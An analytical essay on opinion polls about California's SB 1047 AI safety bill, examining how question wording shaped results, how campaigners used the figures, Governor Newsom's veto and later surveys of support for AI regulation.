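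There is also some evidence that wording explains the disagreement. Binder and YouGov described the bill in almost the same way and found 77% and 78% support, although Binder polled Californians in May by phone, email and text message, and YouGov polled the whole country online in September. Such close agreement suggests that the date, place and method of interviewing did not matter a great deal, but these are only two polls, and the effects of those differences could have cancelled out.

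Wording is therefore the most likely main cause of the gap, if "wording" includes what respondents read just before the question, but this isn't proven. Bold Decision and AIPI may have surveyed different kinds of people, and their results can't separate the effect of the phrase about small start-ups from the effect of the previous question's mention of 11 million jobs.

A split-ballot experiment could have settled most of this. With a sample of 2,000 Californians, a pollster could have asked half the Chamber's question and the other half the joint poll's, and asked half of each group the question about jobs first. The resulting four groups of 500 would have been large enough to detect differences of roughly six points between any two. No pollster appears to have run such an experiment on SB 1047, though both camps were already paying for samples of about a thousand people each.

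## How the polls were used before the veto and what weight they deserved

AIPI interviewed Californians for its first SB 1047 poll on 9 July 2024. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published the results with a statement from its executive director, Anthony Aguirre. He said that people and companies with money at stake were running a "massive, ongoing disinformation effort" against the bill, and that the poll confirmed how little effect they were having. A single poll can't show that, because AIPI had no earlier figure of its own for comparison, and any respondent who first heard of SB 1047 from the questionnaire wouldn't have heard the campaign against it.

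### A mandate against the amendments

Anthropic had asked legislators to soften the bill, so in early August AIPI ran another poll, asking voters about the provisions at stake. Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill that tech companies "haven't gotten their hands on".

| Issue in AIPI's August poll | Stricter option | Weaker option | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
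| Frontier Model Division | Keep it: 56% | Remove it: 16% | Removed |
| When the law should act | Before any harm: 69% | Only after catastrophic harm: 17% | Civil penalties for developers only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Published safety protocols | No redactions: 51% | Redactions allowed: 25% | Redactions allowed |

Senator Wiener, the bill's author, became the first politician to set aside AIPI's mandate when he amended the bill ten days after AIPI finished interviewing. The final text went against the poll's majority on the Division and on redactions, and largely against it on penalties.

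Wiener had reasons to drop the Division. He needed votes, and after the amendments Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as The American Prospect reported. The 56% was also a weak basis for a mandate, since most respondents had probably never heard of the Division before AIPI described it. AIPI's late August poll can't show whether respondents minded losing the Division, because its description of the bill never mentioned it.

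### The Chamber's turn

The California Chamber of Commerce got its poll into Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes. The main account of this is Garrison Lovely's article in The American Prospect, which says the Chamber did not publish the full results at first and added them quietly later. The delay matters because readers who saw that voters opposed the bill by 46% to 28% couldn't yet see the question that had produced those numbers. The newsletter does seem to have acknowledged that other polls found more support than opposition.

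Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, used the Chamber's result to argue for the bill. She told Lovely that even with such leading questions, the Chamber "couldn't muster a majority opposition". This argument is weak because nobody knows how much opposition questions like that should produce.

The Assembly passed the bill despite the Chamber's poll, though the poll may have lost the bill some votes. There is no evidence that any legislator voted for the bill because of AIPI's numbers.

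### Polls for one reader

After the legislature had finished with SB 1047, Economic Security Project Action released its national YouGov poll on 18 September, describing the bill as "sitting on" Newsom's desk. To support the 80% figure in its headline, the group cited Binder's California result and a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of the state's Latino voters backed the bill. AIPI had finished interviewing for the joint poll four days before this release.

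The governor was in his second and last term, so he could not lose re-election over the bill. A national sample makes more sense as a message to him as a possible presidential candidate, but Economic Security Project Action did not say this was its purpose.

By then Newsom had already sounded doubtful in public. On 17 September he told the Dreamforce technology conference that he feared a "chilling effect" on AI development. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he added, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He also said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. A note by the law firm Covington & Burling quotes him as worrying particularly about the open-source community.

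Newsom's most revealing remarks are in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He described watching two leaders in the field argue backstage over whether he should sign the bill. He said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" and was one of those rare bills where the outcome depends on "who the last person on the call was". In the remarks quoted in these reports, he talked about industry, experts and callers but didn't mention polls or voters, though he may have discussed them elsewhere.

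The newspaper itself did not give a figure from any SB 1047 poll. It wrote that the public "appears torn" and cited a Pew Research Center finding from the previous year that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. It applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the setting in which people used it was risky. And it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He also warned that the bill could curtail innovation.

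In his veto message, Newsom mentioned the public as people to protect and as people the bill might falsely reassure, but he never mentioned their opinion of the bill. This doesn't show that he ignored the polls. Even if he had studied every one of them, he would have had little reason to cite figures that went against his decision. The message also doesn't show whether the polls made him hesitate.

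In explaining his veto, Newsom agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act without Congress. Those are roughly the ideas that won the largest majorities in the polls. He objected to the size threshold, which AIPI's July questionnaire and the description in the joint poll both left out. AIPI's finding that 74% of Californians wanted safety measures for advanced AI therefore did not conflict with his position.

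### Did lobbying beat a popular bill?

After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in the polls in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, which also quoted Olle describing a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action". Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* attributed the veto to an industry pressure campaign.

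Lovely made the fullest case in The Guardian. His evidence is enough to refute the claim by prominent opponents that "literally no one wants this". He listed six statewide polls, an average of two-thirds of each chamber voting in favour, and years of national surveys in which people worried about AI and did not trust companies to police themselves. He conceded that groups sympathetic to the bill were behind the polls, but pointed out that 62% still supported it when an opponent helped to write the question.

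He wrote that support rose over time, but support in the joint poll, the last of the California polls, was eight points lower than in AIPI's late August poll. He also wrote that all six polls presented arguments for and against the bill. He didn't list the six, but if Binder's poll was one of them, this is wrong, because its main question contained no argument against the bill.

The evidence about lobbying is circumstantial. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, but this covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. One was the investor Ron Conway. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought Conway was probably the person Newsom owed most, and wrote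 that Conway "apparently" lobbied against the bill.

Supporters found further evidence in the veto message. Newsom had spent September worrying that the bill would chill innovation, then complained in the message that it left out small models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, concluded that a bill with a lower threshold would have had a worse chance. He is surely right, but that doesn't show that donors decided the matter. Mowshowitz himself listed three possible explanations: worry about the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. The first needs no hidden motive. Newsom openly stated in the message that he preferred regulating risky uses of AI to regulating large models, and a person can hold that view, wisely or not, while also fearing for California's lead.

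Newsom also went against the industry on other bills. That year he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta.

One argument that public opinion played a role in the decision concerns the veto's timing. Ball suggested that Newsom had timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers game, when few people would be paying attention, and Mowshowitz inferred that he wanted to hide it because the bill was popular. The deadline for acting on bills could also explain the timing, since 29 September was almost the last day Newsom could have chosen.

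### The case for discounting the polls

Mowshowitz supported SB 1047 and thought the joint poll had vindicated AIPI's wording, but he said the objection that voters had given little thought to this low-salience issue was "still highly valid". He separately reported Ball's view that voters' preferences should not determine whether the bill was good. If Ball is right, even a perfect poll would not show whether the bill was good, whereas the salience objection concerns only how much these particular polls reveal.

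The strongest evidence for that second objection comes from the supporters' own data. In July, 38% of AIPI's respondents were unsure how their legislators should vote, minutes after reading arguments from both sides. In the joint poll, a 37-point lead shrank to 15 points in a later question that listed prominent people on each side. Opinions that move so far within one questionnaire might move further in a real campaign.

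Pollsters can partly answer this objection by briefing respondents more fully. In a University of Maryland survey about a treaty on autonomous weapons, people judged each side's arguments before giving their own view. Majorities of 60–64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, 74–81% found the arguments for it convincing, and 74% ended up in favour. This result is harder to dismiss as a reaction to one slanted sentence, but it reflects the views of people who have thought about a treaty more than most voters ever will.

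The objection has limits too, because few voters follow most bills, and a legislator who ignored every low-information poll would have little idea what the public wanted between elections. People who have never heard of a computing threshold can still have a settled preference for caution. The objection also applies at least as strongly to the Chamber's poll, whose respondents knew no more about the bill and heard only one side.

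### How much voters cared

AIPI measured salience directly in July by asking whether people would be more or less likely to vote for their state representative if that person had supported SB 1047.

| AIPI, July 2024 | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A point in the legislator's favour | 38% | 47% | 29% | 30% |
| A point against the legislator | 16% | 11% | 15% | 25% |
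| No difference | 47% | 42% | 56% | 45% |

Supporting the bill looked safe and mildly helpful for a legislator, but the largest group of respondents said it would make no difference to their vote. While 59% supported the bill, only 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a legislator who backed it, so at least 21% of the sample supported SB 1047 without being more likely to vote on that basis. Even the 38% is probably too high, because the question named one issue and left out other factors that affect elections, such as party, prices and crime.

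In its August release, AIPI acknowledged, as it usually did, that AI had low salience. The same release included Colson's claim of an "undeniable public mandate." Both can be true if "mandate" means only that more people agree than disagree. Politicians usually mean something stronger by the word, and the July figures don't support a mandate in that sense.

Toscano and Stone (2026) used a better design in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They showed each respondent one hypothetical congressional candidate, randomly assigning the candidate's party and position on AI. Supporting liability for AI companies that harm children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting a federal ban on state AI regulation hurt Republican candidates in strongly Republican states. Random assignment allows a fair comparison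 of positions, but it can't show how many people would really change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise taking those answers "with a grain of salt".

Polls before the 2026 midterm elections showed the same gap between the policies people prefer and the issues they put first. In September, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Yet respondents to an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The leading issues in Gallup's polling were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

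### What the polls of 2025 and 2026 add

Most pollsters with other methods and interests have not found much less support for regulation than AIPI did in 2024, which suggests that AIPI's wording did not create the support it found.

The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. It used a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random instead of taking volunteers. In June and July 2026, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The question describes no bill and mentions no biological weapons, so little in its wording could steer respondents. Four months earlier, 65% had said "too little", a difference within the margin of error.

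Annenberg's results also bear on whether people have real opinions about AI. It interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, and their answers about AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between waves, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and random answering would give about 0. Annenberg didn't report a correlation for the question on regulation. Opposition to new local data centres rose quickly, from 49% to 61%. Evidently, a general wish for more regulation can hold steady while opinion on a particular measure changes a lot.

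The Institute for Family Studies opposes a federal ban on state AI laws, but it tried to word its questions neutrally. Toscano and Stone cited several respondents' complaints of a pro-AI bias as evidence that it had succeeded. That isn't strong evidence, since people angry about AI may think any neutral question favours it. The survey found that 71% viewed AI negatively, but it offered two negative answers, two positive ones and nothing in between. Annenberg let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, and about 40% were negative. The questions differed in other ways, but the missing middle option probably explains much of the gap.

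Toscano and Stone's questions about penalties came closest to the subject of SB 1047. About 70% of respondents supported major fines for a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist, or went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% supported them when an AI gave a student wrong study help, so respondents were not agreeing to punish AI companies for just anything.

AIPI has changed its methods since 2024. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters, mostly making them choose between two policies, and ran split-ballot experiments on some questions. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, but the proposals differed as well as the wording, so the 19-point range doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The results on data centres allow a cleaner comparison. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57% chose a local ban, but only 38%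 did when the alternative came with safety rules.

Other polls have found less support than AIPI's highest results. A Vanderbilt University poll found that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Support can also fall when a policy involves a trade-off. In a survey by the non-profit Fathom, backing for international cooperation on AI dropped from 47% to 34% when that cooperation placed a requirement on the United States, as Axios reported in *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*.

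The argument over wording has continued. In March 2026 the technology think tank ITIF attacked a survey by Blue Rose Research in *Polling as Propaganda*. Blue Rose had asked people to choose between helping workers, even at some cost to tech companies' profits, and helping tech companies, even if that eliminated jobs. It had also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF found no credible basis for that figure, which deserves the same suspicion as the 11 million new jobs in the Chamber's poll, but it accepted that public anxiety about AI was real. Its criticism concerns what a pollster can conclude from a false choice, and it applies to Blue Rose's questions, not to every poll that finds support for regulation.

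This evidence makes the direction of the 2024 results more believable, but it can't show how much support SB 1047 had. The later surveys are mostly national, and they asked about child safety, data centres and federal rules after two more years of rapid change in AI. Someone who told Annenberg in 2026 that the government had done too little could have opposed SB 1047 for the reason Newsom gave, that it regulated the wrong models.
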